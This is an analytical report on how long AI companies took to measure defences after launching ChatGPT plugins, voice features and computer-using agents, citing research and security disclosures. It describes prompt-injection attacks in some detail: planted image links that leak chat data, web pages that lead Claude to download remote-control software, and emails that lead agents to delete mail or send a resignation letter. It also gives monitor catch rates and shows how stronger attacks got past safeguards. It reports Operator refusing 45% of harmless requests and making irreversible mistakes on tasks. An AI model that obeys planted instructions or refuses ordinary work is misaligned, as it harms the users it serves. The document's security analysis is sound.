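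The leak still worked in December, when Rehberger demonstrated it to an audience with a consenting volunteer. The next day he found that ChatGPT's web version had begun checking with an OpenAI server whether an image address was safe before loading it. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, described the change on 21 December, 256 days after Rehberger's report, and called it "half-baked". The iPhone app didn't yet have the check.

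Rehberger tried the check on 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine got through. He could still leak the word "hi", one letter at a time. He considered this much slower and easier to notice than the original leak, and called the change a step in the right direction (Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*). If this quick test counts as a measurement, the safety lag for this leak was 273 days from the launch of plugins. The check limited one way of getting data out but did not affect how often the model followed planted instructions.

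Missing research doesn't easily explain this delay. Browsers already let a website restrict the addresses from which it loads images, and Rehberger notes that other companies had fixed the same leak by other means. Such a restriction would have kept ChatGPT from displaying some images from other sites. That may have made the product worse, but OpenAI could have accepted it in April.

### What Iqbal and colleagues found in the store

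Rehberger picked plugins that looked promising to an attacker, so his results can't show how common the problems were. Iqbal and colleagues were more systematic. They listed the ways users, plugins and the ChatGPT platform could each attack the others, drawing on known attacks on phones, websites and smart-home devices. They then collected the manifests and specifications of all 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023, added a few later ones, and read them for signs that an attack on the list might apply. When a plugin looked suspicious, they installed and tested it. They revised the list of attacks as they went, and finished the analysis on 31 July.

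The researchers found 37 plugins that could manipulate users, 35 that could harvest their data, and 27 that could help someone take over an account on another service. Twelve could capture requests meant for another plugin, and six could take control of the ChatGPT session itself. A plugin can appear in more than one category, so the counts shouldn't be added together. The counts describe potential harm. The researchers attacked nobody, and they stress that a risky design may come from a bug or bad practice rather than malice.

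One of their examples, ChatSSHPlug, was a tool for managing servers that asked users to type passwords or private keys into the chat. Another, AMZPRO, wrote product descriptions for Amazon sellers, and its own description included an instruction to reply in English. Once a user had enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. The developer probably meant well, but the description was meant only to indicate when to use the plugin, and it affected the whole conversation. A hostile developer could have put a more harmful instruction there.

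A third case involved two shopping plugins, Tira and Jio, which both sold from Tira's store. When users had enabled both and asked for Tira by name, the request went to Jio. The model had to choose between two similar descriptions and chose the wrong one, without anyone having hacked anything.

OpenAI replied that it appreciated the work but the issues posed no security risk to the platform. That may be true if "the platform" means OpenAI's own systems. The researchers answered that users and plugins were also at risk. They also learned that at least one plugin developer had reported its problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

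Iqbal and colleagues took most of their proposed remedies from older platforms. A company could host the plugins' code, so that developers couldn't change it unnoticed after review. It could give each plugin narrow permissions, as phones do with apps, and run plugins separately, as browsers do with websites. In ChatGPT, all the enabled plugins shared one conversation. Separating them, using a basic technique that was already years old, would have made it harder to plan a trip with three plugins at once, and it wouldn't have prevented a hostile page from misleading the model. But it would have kept the page from gaining access to the mailbox.

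OpenAI launched plugins before researchers had worked out how to resist planted instructions, and that research is still unfinished. OpenAI also ignored existing practices, such as permissions, isolation and limits on images, that would have reduced what an attacker could gain. None of the repairs came with a figure for how often planted instructions still succeeded. On this evidence, the safety research on the main harm was still incomplete when OpenAI dropped the product.

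### Did the successors inherit the problem?

In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could build without programming. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI later emailed developers about phasing out plugins, though its head of developer relations said they "aren't going away yet". By 2024 plugins had become "Actions" inside GPTs, which, according to Iqbal and colleagues, had a similar structure. The plugin store was gone, but a model still read descriptions of outside services, chose when to call them and took in whatever they returned.

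Problems with the image check also continued for years. In December 2024 the security company Tenable told OpenAI of a way around it, and Tenable (2025) listed no fix when it published the advisory. Later Tenable's *HackedGPT* described seven weaknesses in ChatGPT, some of them present with GPT-5, that could let planted instructions expose a user's chat history and stored memories. Al Jazeera's *ثغرة بشات جي بي تي تكشف عن بياناتك وتفتح الباب أمام القراصنة* reported that in June 2026 researchers again got ChatGPT to display links and images planted in pages it was summarising, which could reveal a user's internet address and other data. Tenable and the other firms that find these flaws sell security products, so they have a reason to make the flaws sound alarming, but the findings fit a pattern that independent researchers had described since 2023.

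The closest match to the email demonstration came in September 2026. Researchers at Check Point, another security company, got ChatGPT to retrieve data from a victim's connected Gmail account and pass it to an attacker's session within one ordinary reply (TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*). An attacker could hide the instructions in a prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT. The only sign was a small notice that ChatGPT had "Talked to Gmail", according to ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*. The data left through an internal service that different users' sessions shared, and OpenAI shut that service down.

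This attack needed a much more obscure way to get data out than the one in 2023, when a web reader could simply open the attacker's page. OpenAI may have closed the easier routes, though a single case is weak evidence. The first half of the attack had hardly changed, since a stranger's instructions still led the model to open a private mailbox.

OpenAI has since brought back the name "plugins". It has set 11 December 2026 as the standard date for retiring custom GPTs (OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*). The new plugins bundle written instructions with connected apps such as Gmail or Slack (Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026)). Builders will often have to recreate their GPTs' Actions as connectors or through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools (Info Data 2026). ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically when it seems relevant (OpenAI's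 *Plugins in ChatGPT*).

The controls are much better than they were in 2023. Apps have separate permissions for reading and writing, some actions need the user's approval, and administrators can restrict what an app may do. These are largely the kinds of protection Iqbal and colleagues recommended. They limit the damage when the model follows the wrong instructions, as long as the permissions stay as the user left them. *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (Antipov, July 2026) reported that the permissions of a third of the connectors for Claude and ChatGPT had changed within six weeks without a new security check.

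## What new harms came with voice, and did delaying it help?

OpenAI took longer to release realistic speech than it had taken to release plugins. It demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT on 13 May 2024, gave it to a small group of paying users on 30 July and began the wider release on 24 September, 134 days after the demonstration. By then it had tested defences against voice imitation and speaker identification. It had reported no defence against users becoming attached to the chatbot, although its testers had noticed signs of this. Another company, ElevenLabs, had been letting the public clone voices since January 2023.

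### ElevenLabs and the celebrity voices

The start-up ElevenLabs announced the beta of its speech generator on 23 January 2023, according to Futurism. Six days later, 4chan users were posting clips in which voices like those of Emma Watson, Joe Rogan and Ben Shapiro made racist remarks. Vice reported that the posters appeared to have used the company's product. The next day, ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" but gave no details. Many of the 4chan posts named the company, and some users claimed that it had banned them, according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023).

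International Business Times quotes three ideas that ElevenLabs put to its users. The company could require payment details or an identity document before allowing anyone to clone a voice, make customers read out a set text to show that the voice was theirs, or close the cloning tool and check every request by hand. On 1 February it announced milder measures. Free users would lose the ability to create custom voices, and the company would ban accounts reported for harmful content and launch a tool to detect AI-generated audio (The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023)).

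That was nine days after the launch, about as long as Microsoft took to introduce its turn cap. A charge deters people cloning celebrities for fun and leaves a payment record, but it's a small obstacle to someone planning a fraud. The detection tool helps only after a clip is circulating. These early reports include no figure for how far misuse fell, so they provide no date for a mitigation with a measured effect.

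The reading test would have addressed the harm more directly. A person with an old recording of Emma Watson can't easily get her to read a new sentence, though they might use another cloning tool to fake the reading. ElevenLabs could have launched with any of the restrictions it considered, since none needed a research breakthrough.

### OpenAI keeps Voice Engine back

OpenAI had its own voice-cloning model, called Voice Engine, by late 2022. It needs a text and a 15-second recording of the speaker, so a voicemail greeting might be long enough for an impostor to clone someone's voice. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result sounds like that speaker reading the text. OpenAI doesn't have to retrain the model for each new speaker.

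OpenAI released products built on Voice Engine while keeping the model's cloning feature private. The first was ChatGPT's original voice mode in September 2023, followed in November by a text-to-speech service for developers. Both offered only preset voices, which OpenAI had made with professional actors. A few partner companies began testing the cloning feature late that year.

On 29 March 2024, OpenAI publicly described its synthetic voice feature in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) and said it would not release it widely yet. It cited "serious risks, which are especially top of mind in an election year". Fortune (2024) reported a recent case in New Hampshire, where thousands of voters received automated calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice shortly before the primary.

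The partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it. It also said that any broad release of such technology would need a check that the speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go" list to prevent voices too similar to those of prominent people.

More than a year later, Voice Engine was still available only to a short list of partners, according to BGR. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was selling voice cloning, but only to customers it had approved. It requires the speaker to record a fixed sentence of consent, rejects a sample from a different speaker and allows each organisation at most 20 cloned voices. The consent check is the one OpenAI had called for in 2024, and it is close to the reading test ElevenLabs had suggested in January 2023. OpenAI doesn't call the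 product Voice Engine, and it may be a successor.

Any developer can now also create a voice from a written description, without a recording or consent. OpenAI tells developers not to ask for an imitation of a named person. It warns that the resulting voices may not be unique, so a voice could resemble a real person's even if nobody asked for that.

Holding Voice Engine back kept one good cloning tool away from fraudsters for more than a year. It probably made little difference to total fraud, because several start-ups were already selling the same kind of tool, as Fortune pointed out at the time. OpenAI also hoped that its preview would persuade banks to stop accepting voices as proof of identity. That change would protect people whichever tool a fraudster used, but it depends on the banks, and a company can publish such a warning without delaying a product.

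### From the demonstration to the first users

In ChatGPT's original voice mode, one model turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. The language model never received the sound of the user's voice and had no control over the voice that answered. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, uses a single neural network to take in and produce sound. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives its average response time as 320 milliseconds, about as fast as a person in conversation.

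OpenAI demonstrated the new voice mode on 13 May, a day before Google's developer conference, and released only the text version of the model at first. Within a week, the company was in a dispute over Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices. The actress Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*, said Sky sounded remarkably like her and that she had turned down Sam Altman's request to voice the product. OpenAI withdrew Sky and said a different actress had recorded it in her natural voice.

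Sky had been in ChatGPT since September 2023, so the dispute was not about a fault in GPT-4o. It did show a gap in the policy of allowing only preset voices, which can stop a model from using unapproved voices but doesn't help when the complaint is about an approved one. OpenAI had recommended a no-go list for cloning services less than two months earlier. A similar check on its own presets might have caught the problem.

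On 7 June OpenAI wrote that it was still red-teaming GPT-4o's audio and developing new classifiers, programs that sort material into categories such as allowed and forbidden. It had planned to give the voice mode to a small group of subscribers in late June, but on 25 June it announced that it needed "one more month to reach our bar to launch". It said it was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", working on the user experience and preparing its infrastructure "to scale to millions". Only the first of these reasons is about safety, and OpenAI didn't say how much of the delay was due to it.

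The testing schedule makes OpenAI's safety reason for the delay believable. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested the model from early March to late June. They worked in four phases and used the real iPhone app, with live conversations, only in the last one. Under the original plan, subscribers would have received the voice mode just as the testers were finishing, leaving OpenAI almost no time to act on the findings.

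The first subscribers got the voice feature 35 days after the announcement. OpenAI published the system card, which contained the test results, nine days later, on 8 August.

### What OpenAI had fixed by August

| Risk | Mitigation | Early model | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an unapproved voice | Preset voices and a classifier that stops any other voice | Not given | Classifier caught 100% of meaningful deviations |
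| Identifying a person by voice | Training to refuse | 83% of cases handled correctly | 98% |
| Guessing personal traits from a voice | Training to refuse or hedge | 60% handled correctly | 84% |
| Disallowed content in speech | Refusal training and filters on transcripts | Not given | 93% of replies not unsafe, against 95% in text |
| Emotional attachment | None reported | Not measured | Not measured |

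A model that generates sound directly can, in principle, produce any voice, including the user's. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o answered people in an imitation of their own voice without being asked to. To prevent this, OpenAI trained the model on examples spoken in the approved voices and added a separate classifier. As the model speaks, the classifier compares the audio with the preset voice the user has chosen and cuts off the output if they don't match.

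On OpenAI's own test set, this classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation, in English and in other languages, though that word leaves some room for judgement about which deviations count. Between 4% and 5% of its alarms were false, and a false alarm can end a harmless conversation. Even so, the classifier is the most convincing defence in the system card, because it still works when the model misbehaves. The plugin defences of 2023 mostly lacked a safeguard like this.

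Voices also identify people. Someone could record a stranger in a café and ask the model who was speaking. The old voice mode couldn't have answered from the sound because its language model only received a transcript. After training, GPT-4o correctly refused 98% of such requests, but it also wrongly refused about one in six of the requests it was meant to answer, such as naming the source of a famous quotation. OpenAI also trained it to decline questions about a speaker's intelligence and to hedge its answers about a speaker's accent. The released model still got these wrong 16% of the time.

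Tone is harder to police, because the same words can be a joke or a threat depending on how a person says them, and a transcript doesn't record the difference. OpenAI's filters worked on transcripts, and its tests mostly did too. Staff used Voice Engine to read existing written prompts aloud, then scored the text of the replies. GPT-4o's training to refuse harmful written requests carried over well to speech on this test, which used clean synthetic audio. OpenAI acknowledged that real intonation, background noise and people talking over one another might change the results. It had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour, and it listed the countermeasures as early or unfinished.

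The red-teamers also worried that false claims would be more persuasive in an emotional voice. OpenAI tested this on more than 3,800 people in US states with uncompetitive Senate races, measuring how much each kind of audio shifted their hypothetical party preference. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by humans, and its live conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. These results were reassuring about the 2024 model, but a synthetic voice can talk to many more people than a person can, even if it is somewhat less persuasive.

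For voice imitation and speaker identification, then, the safety lag is zero.

### Attachment, studied after the release

OpenAI's early testers sometimes spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign but wanted to know what would happen over a longer period. It worried that a human-sounding voice could lead people to trust the model too much, and that some might feel less need for human company. It said it intended to study this further.

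Phang, Lampe and colleagues began studying emotional use of ChatGPT in the last quarter of 2024, after the wide release of GPT-4o's voice mode. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), they used a language model to search 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024 for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. The old voice mode, which had slower and stiffer replies, produced slightly more of them than GPT-4o's did. The researchers suggest that people may not yet have been used to the new mode. It's also possible that realistic speech mattered less than talking aloud.

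They then analysed more than three million conversations and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the new voice mode for three months. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did.

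People choose whether to type or talk, so we can't tell from these figures how voice affects them. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested this in a randomised trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

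When the trial assigned people at random to text or voice, text conversations contained more emotional cues than spoken ones, the reverse of the pattern in the ChatGPT analysis. Part of the difference may come from the counting, since the trial counted cues per message and the ChatGPT analysis counted them per conversation. But the simplest explanation is that people who want to discuss their feelings are more likely to choose voice than people who want help with a spreadsheet.

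For the same amount of daily use, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and dependent at the end of the month than the text group, and their use was slightly less problematic. The largest coefficient was 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, for dependence in the engaging-voice group. The advantage shrank as daily use rose. Among heavy users, those with the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more problematic use than those who typed.

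The phrase "for a given amount of daily use" matters because participants with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, 42% more than the text group's 4.35 minutes. Across the whole trial, people who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent at the end. If an engaging voice keeps people talking, and talking longer harms them, then holding time constant hides part of the harm. The bias could also run the other way, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked for longer.

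The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people better or worse off overall. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the results can't be reliably applied to someone who talks to a chatbot all evening. This evidence neither establishes that voice makes people dependent nor rules it out.

The engaging voice ignored a user's discomfort or need for space in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text, according to an automated classifier. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been cutting people off mid-thought.

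### A more human voice in 2026

OpenAI added tests for attachment gradually. In October 2025, with an update to GPT-5, it created a set of test conversations to check for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence. On 8 July 2026 it replaced ChatGPT's voice model with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time and says "mhmm" while the user talks. By then more than 150 million people a week were speaking to ChatGPT through voice or dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The Decoder wrote that a more human-sounding system would probably increase the risk of dependency.

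This time OpenAI tested for attachment before the launch. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares the new model with the voice mode it replaced, using two sets of prompts. OpenAI wrote one set and converted it to speech, and took the other from users who had agreed to share their audio.

| Test | Previous voice mode | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, synthetic prompts | 72% | 91% |
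| Emotional reliance, real user audio | 88% | 82% |
| Self-harm, real user audio | 89% | 96% |
| Illicit behaviour, real user audio | 74% | 97% |

The figures are shares of safe replies on deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often things go wrong in ordinary use. GPT-Live did much better than the old model on the synthetic attachment prompts but no better on the real ones, where the share fell from 88% to 82%, a drop OpenAI notes isn't statistically significant. But OpenAI had built the real-audio set around cases the old model handled poorly, which should have made the new model look better by comparison, as it did for self-harm and illicit behaviour. OpenAI says that real conversations tend to be longer and more ambiguous than synthetic ones. Attachment may be especially hard to recognise in them, because a warm reply can be kind on its own but become a problem after many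 others like it.

If the synthetic result counts as a measured effect, the safety lag for attachment was 708 days, from the first voice users in July 2024 to GPT-Live. The true lag may be shorter, because an earlier update could have helped without OpenAI reporting it. Both tests score only the model's responses, not whether people become less dependent, which is the harm in question. OpenAI said at the launch that it was starting longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance among users.

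OpenAI was also late to watermark GPT-Live's audio as a guard against deception. It began on 31 July 2026, 23 days after the launch, although it had watermarked Voice Engine's output in the 2024 preview. A watermark lets people check whether a recording came from OpenAI, but it doesn't help with calls made using another company's software.

### How much the extra month achieved

The delay of summer 2024 was most useful for harms that OpenAI could define precisely. For example, engineers can test whether a voice matches an approved one thousands of times in an afternoon. The new classifiers were still in development on 7 June, and the delay gave OpenAI more than seven weeks to finish them, instead of about three on the original schedule. OpenAI hasn't said which defences it completed in the extra time, and some or all of them might have been ready anyway.

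The month's delay made no visible difference to attachment, though it might have. The later trial lasted 28 days, less than the delay. Recruiting people and analysing the results takes much longer, but red-teaming had started in March, and another eight weeks passed between the first subscribers and the wide release. A trial planned in the spring could have produced at least preliminary results by September. It would probably have missed the small group of very heavy users, whom Phang and colleagues found by searching the records of a service that already had hundreds of millions of users.

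## What happened when models were allowed to operate a computer?

Anthropic released a public beta on 22 October 2024 that let Claude look at a computer screen, move the cursor and type. OpenAI launched a similar product, Operator, on 23 January 2025. Each company warned about prompt injection on launch day and has since published attack success rates, which OpenAI had not done for plugins. The rates range from 0% to 78.6%, partly because the models and safeguards differed and partly because the companies changed the strength of the attacks and the number of attempts from one test to the next.

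### From screenshot to click

A model that operates a computer works in a loop:

1. The software around the model takes a screenshot and sends it to the model.
2. The model interprets the picture and decides what to do next.
3. The model replies with an action, such as text to type or a position to click, which it finds by counting pixels across the screen.
4. The software carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the loop starts again.

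Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares how Claude sees the screen to a flipbook. Claude sees a series of still pictures, so it can miss a notification that appears only briefly. Anthropic had trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Claude still performed far worse than people on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. It scored 14.9%, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model and 70% to 75% for people.

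A ChatGPT plugin could make only the requests its developer had listed, whereas a model with a mouse and keyboard can use any program on the screen and any account the user has signed in to. Rehberger's 2023 email theft needed two plugins, but a browser signed in to webmail gives a model access to both web pages and email. Browsers normally stop one website from interfering with another. Researchers at the security company Zenity point out in Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* that this protection stops working when an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions) moves between sites on the user's behalf.

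Mistakes also do more harm when a model operates a computer, because the model acts on them itself. A wrong answer in a chat window does nothing until somebody acts on it. Long tasks also give the model many chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its errors, it will spoil about a quarter of all 30-step tasks. Anthropic's staff saw a minor example while recording demonstrations for the launch, when Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage.

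### The beta of October 2024

Anthropic offered computer use to developers first and left most of the precautions to them. Its model card, quoted by Willison (2024), recommended running Claude on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one), limiting its access to sensitive data and websites, and keeping a person involved in sensitive tasks. Anthropic had also trained the model to resist prompt injection, but the card described the attacker as a malicious user. A model that browses the web is more exposed to indirect injection, in which the instructions are planted in content it reads. Anthropic's launch post acknowledged that screenshots could expose Claude to such instructions but gave no attack success rate.

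Within three days of the launch of computer use, Rehberger had built a web page that led Claude to download and run a program, which put the computer under the control of a remote server. Willison (2024) wrote in *ZombAIs* that this should surprise nobody who had been paying attention. Anthropic had warned about exactly this, but Willison still found it jarring how little effort the attack took. The launch came 607 days after Greshake and colleagues described attacks that plant instructions in web pages.

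A developer who followed Anthropic's advice would have lost very little to Rehberger's page, because the hijacked machine would have held nothing of value. But the same precautions ruled out much of what people wanted the product for, such as sorting their email, which requires access to it.

### The Chrome pilot

On 25 August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of a Claude extension for the Chrome browser with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The extension worked in people's own browsers, with their own accounts, rather than on an isolated machine. Claude asked permission before high-risk actions such as making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked it from financial services sites and some other categories of website, and advised people not to use it on sites with sensitive information.

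This time Anthropic published measurements in *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, which describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, run in a mode where Claude could act without asking permission. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the employer led Claude to delete the user's emails. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in invisible form fields, the safeguards lowered the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

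Willison (2025) called the 11.2% attack success rate "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble seeing how releasing such a product without completely reliable protection could be a good idea. Anthropic also said it wanted to get the rate much closer to zero before a wide release. At 11.2%, about one in nine planted attacks works. The risk to an ordinary user also depends on how often they encounter such attacks, which Anthropic did not estimate.

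The extension's safety lag was zero. But Anthropic took 307 days from the 2024 beta to publish a mitigation with a measured effect, and it measured that effect on the extension rather than on the tool developers had been using.

### Why the percentages don't form a trend

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to its other paid plans on 18 December. With the November expansion, it reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for its new model, Opus 4.5. This figure is not directly comparable with the 11.2% from August because Anthropic had changed the test. The August figure came from a fixed set of cases. In November, an automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

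Anthropic also tested its original safeguards against the November attacker, which allows a fairer comparison. With the older model Sonnet 4, 13.8% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 10.7% with the original ones and 2.0% with the improved ones, so the improvement on that test was real. But the original safeguards, which had more than halved the attacks' success rate in August, cut it by less than a quarter in November. With Opus 4.5, they lowered it only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

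| Date | Attacks | What Anthropic tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 fixed cases | Pilot, without new safeguards | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | 123 fixed cases | Pilot, with new safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker | Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | Screen-based tasks, one attempt | Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| February 2026 | Screen-based tasks, 200 attempts | Opus 4.6, with safeguards | 57.1% |
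| August 2026 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5, safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | Opus 5, no safeguards | 3.8% |
| August 2026 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | Current models, all safeguards | 0% to 0.3% |

The 1.4% attack success rate is per attempt, so a persistent attacker has a higher chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, about 50 would give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic wrote that a rate of around 1% was a meaningful risk and that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

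In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 included success rates for repeated attacks. VentureBeat reported that on tasks with a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. If each attempt on the screen-based tasks without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in nearly all cases within 20 attempts. Instead, more than a fifth of cases saw no success in 200 attempts, so some situations must be much safer than others, which an average rate doesn't show.

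The extension became generally available in August 2026. By then, no attack in Anthropic's first test succeeded against its current models, even without the additional safeguards. Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 17.6% of the new attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards, and 16.7% succeeded with the best safeguards of November 2025. On the November test, the improved safeguards had reduced the same model's rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, but nearly all of that benefit disappeared when the attacks changed.

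Anthropic had also changed the model's reasoning settings and how it graded attacks, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, people using Opus 4.5 in Chrome that winter probably had much weaker protection than the announcement suggested. Anthropic had not hidden anything, but it had measured its defences against the attacks it knew about, and more effective attacks existed.

The August results are more convincing as evidence of progress because old and new defences faced the same attacks. The new defences included probes that scan web content for likely attacks and a classifier that checks Claude's actions. With these in place, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked those successes by hand and judged them all low severity. However, Anthropic trains its models on a library of attacks, adding each one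 that succeeds against a current model, and it doesn't say whether it kept the attacks used in this test out of the training. If the models were trained on those attacks, the low rates are partly due to familiarity with them.

Since general availability, Claude has also acted without asking for approval whenever the classifier rates an action as safe and in line with the request, though users can switch this off. Anthropic traded some of its gain in resistance for convenience, so users in August 2026 relied more on the automated defences than pilot users had.

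### Operator's launch

Operator was a research preview for a limited group of users, who could ask it to order groceries or book a table through a browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the dangers by source. The user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a mistake, or a website may be designed to mislead the model.

OpenAI assembled 31 scenarios involving misleading websites to which earlier versions of the model had been vulnerable. Without mitigations, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. With written instructions to be careful, the rate was 47%, and for the final, retrained model it was 23%, or about seven of the 31. Staff who reviewed the remaining failures thought only one was truly concerning.

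OpenAI therefore shipped the product with a defence whose performance it had measured, 93 days after Anthropic's beta. Those 93 days are the safety lag for computer use if a defence from any company counts. The test was narrow, however, because it used scenarios that had fooled older versions. These can show whether known weaknesses have been fixed, but they can't include an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

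OpenAI added a monitor, a separate model that watches the screen and pauses Operator if the screen appears to contain planted instructions. It caught all but one of 77 attacks collected from red-teaming and raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, about one in 300. OpenAI says that after testers found new attacks in one session, it raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. Before that update, the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks, and the 99% figure covers only attacks OpenAI already knew about.

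To measure mistakes, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. No attacker was involved. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were irreversible or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong person
- two cases of removing labels from emails in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
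- the wrong item in a food order

OpenAI's main remedy was to make Operator ask the user before it completed a purchase, sent an email or took other consequential actions. On 607 test tasks, the finished model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which presumably depends on users reading what they approve. Operator also paused on sensitive sites such as email if the user looked away, and it refused most banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks.

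This caution also led Operator to refuse harmless requests. On OpenAI's standard chat test, it turned down 45% of them, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. A newer version in May 2025, built on OpenAI's o3 model, refused harmless tasks less often, and its confirmation rate rose to 94%. OpenAI (2025) also reports that susceptibility to planted instructions fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario on a 31-scenario test. The monitor, which OpenAI called its primary defence, had not changed.

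### ChatGPT agent and Atlas

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool in ChatGPT agent. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) said the product could "do work for you using its own computer". It could also run code and read from connected services such as Google Drive. OpenAI recognised that a successful prompt injection might do more damage than before, because the agent had more tools at once.

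OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the new model was better than both versions of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse than the o3 version at resisting attempts to steal data.

| Share of attacks resisted in the visual browser | Operator, January 2025 model | Operator, o3 model | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
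| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the agent must go and fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

These figures are for the model alone. OpenAI also added monitors, disabled ChatGPT's memory of past conversations so that an attacker couldn't extract it, and restricted what the agent's code could do on the internet. We can't tell how much these measures helped, because OpenAI published no rate for the whole system. But the product gave the model access to more private data, and the model on its own resisted only two-thirds of the attempts to make it fetch such data.

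ChatGPT agent was hardly better than Operator at asking for approval. It asked in 91.0% of the relevant cases, which OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in every test that involved completing a financial transaction. OpenAI's July figures for the two versions of Operator were 90.8% and 92.1%. These were a point or two lower than it had originally reported, so small differences between these products don't mean much.

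OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025 (Fortune's *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (2025)). Its agent worked directly in the user's browser. Two months later, OpenAI announced that an automated attacker it had trained had found a new class of attacks and that it had updated Atlas in response (OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025)). In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email misled the agent into sending the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update, so the update doesn't count as a measured mitigation.

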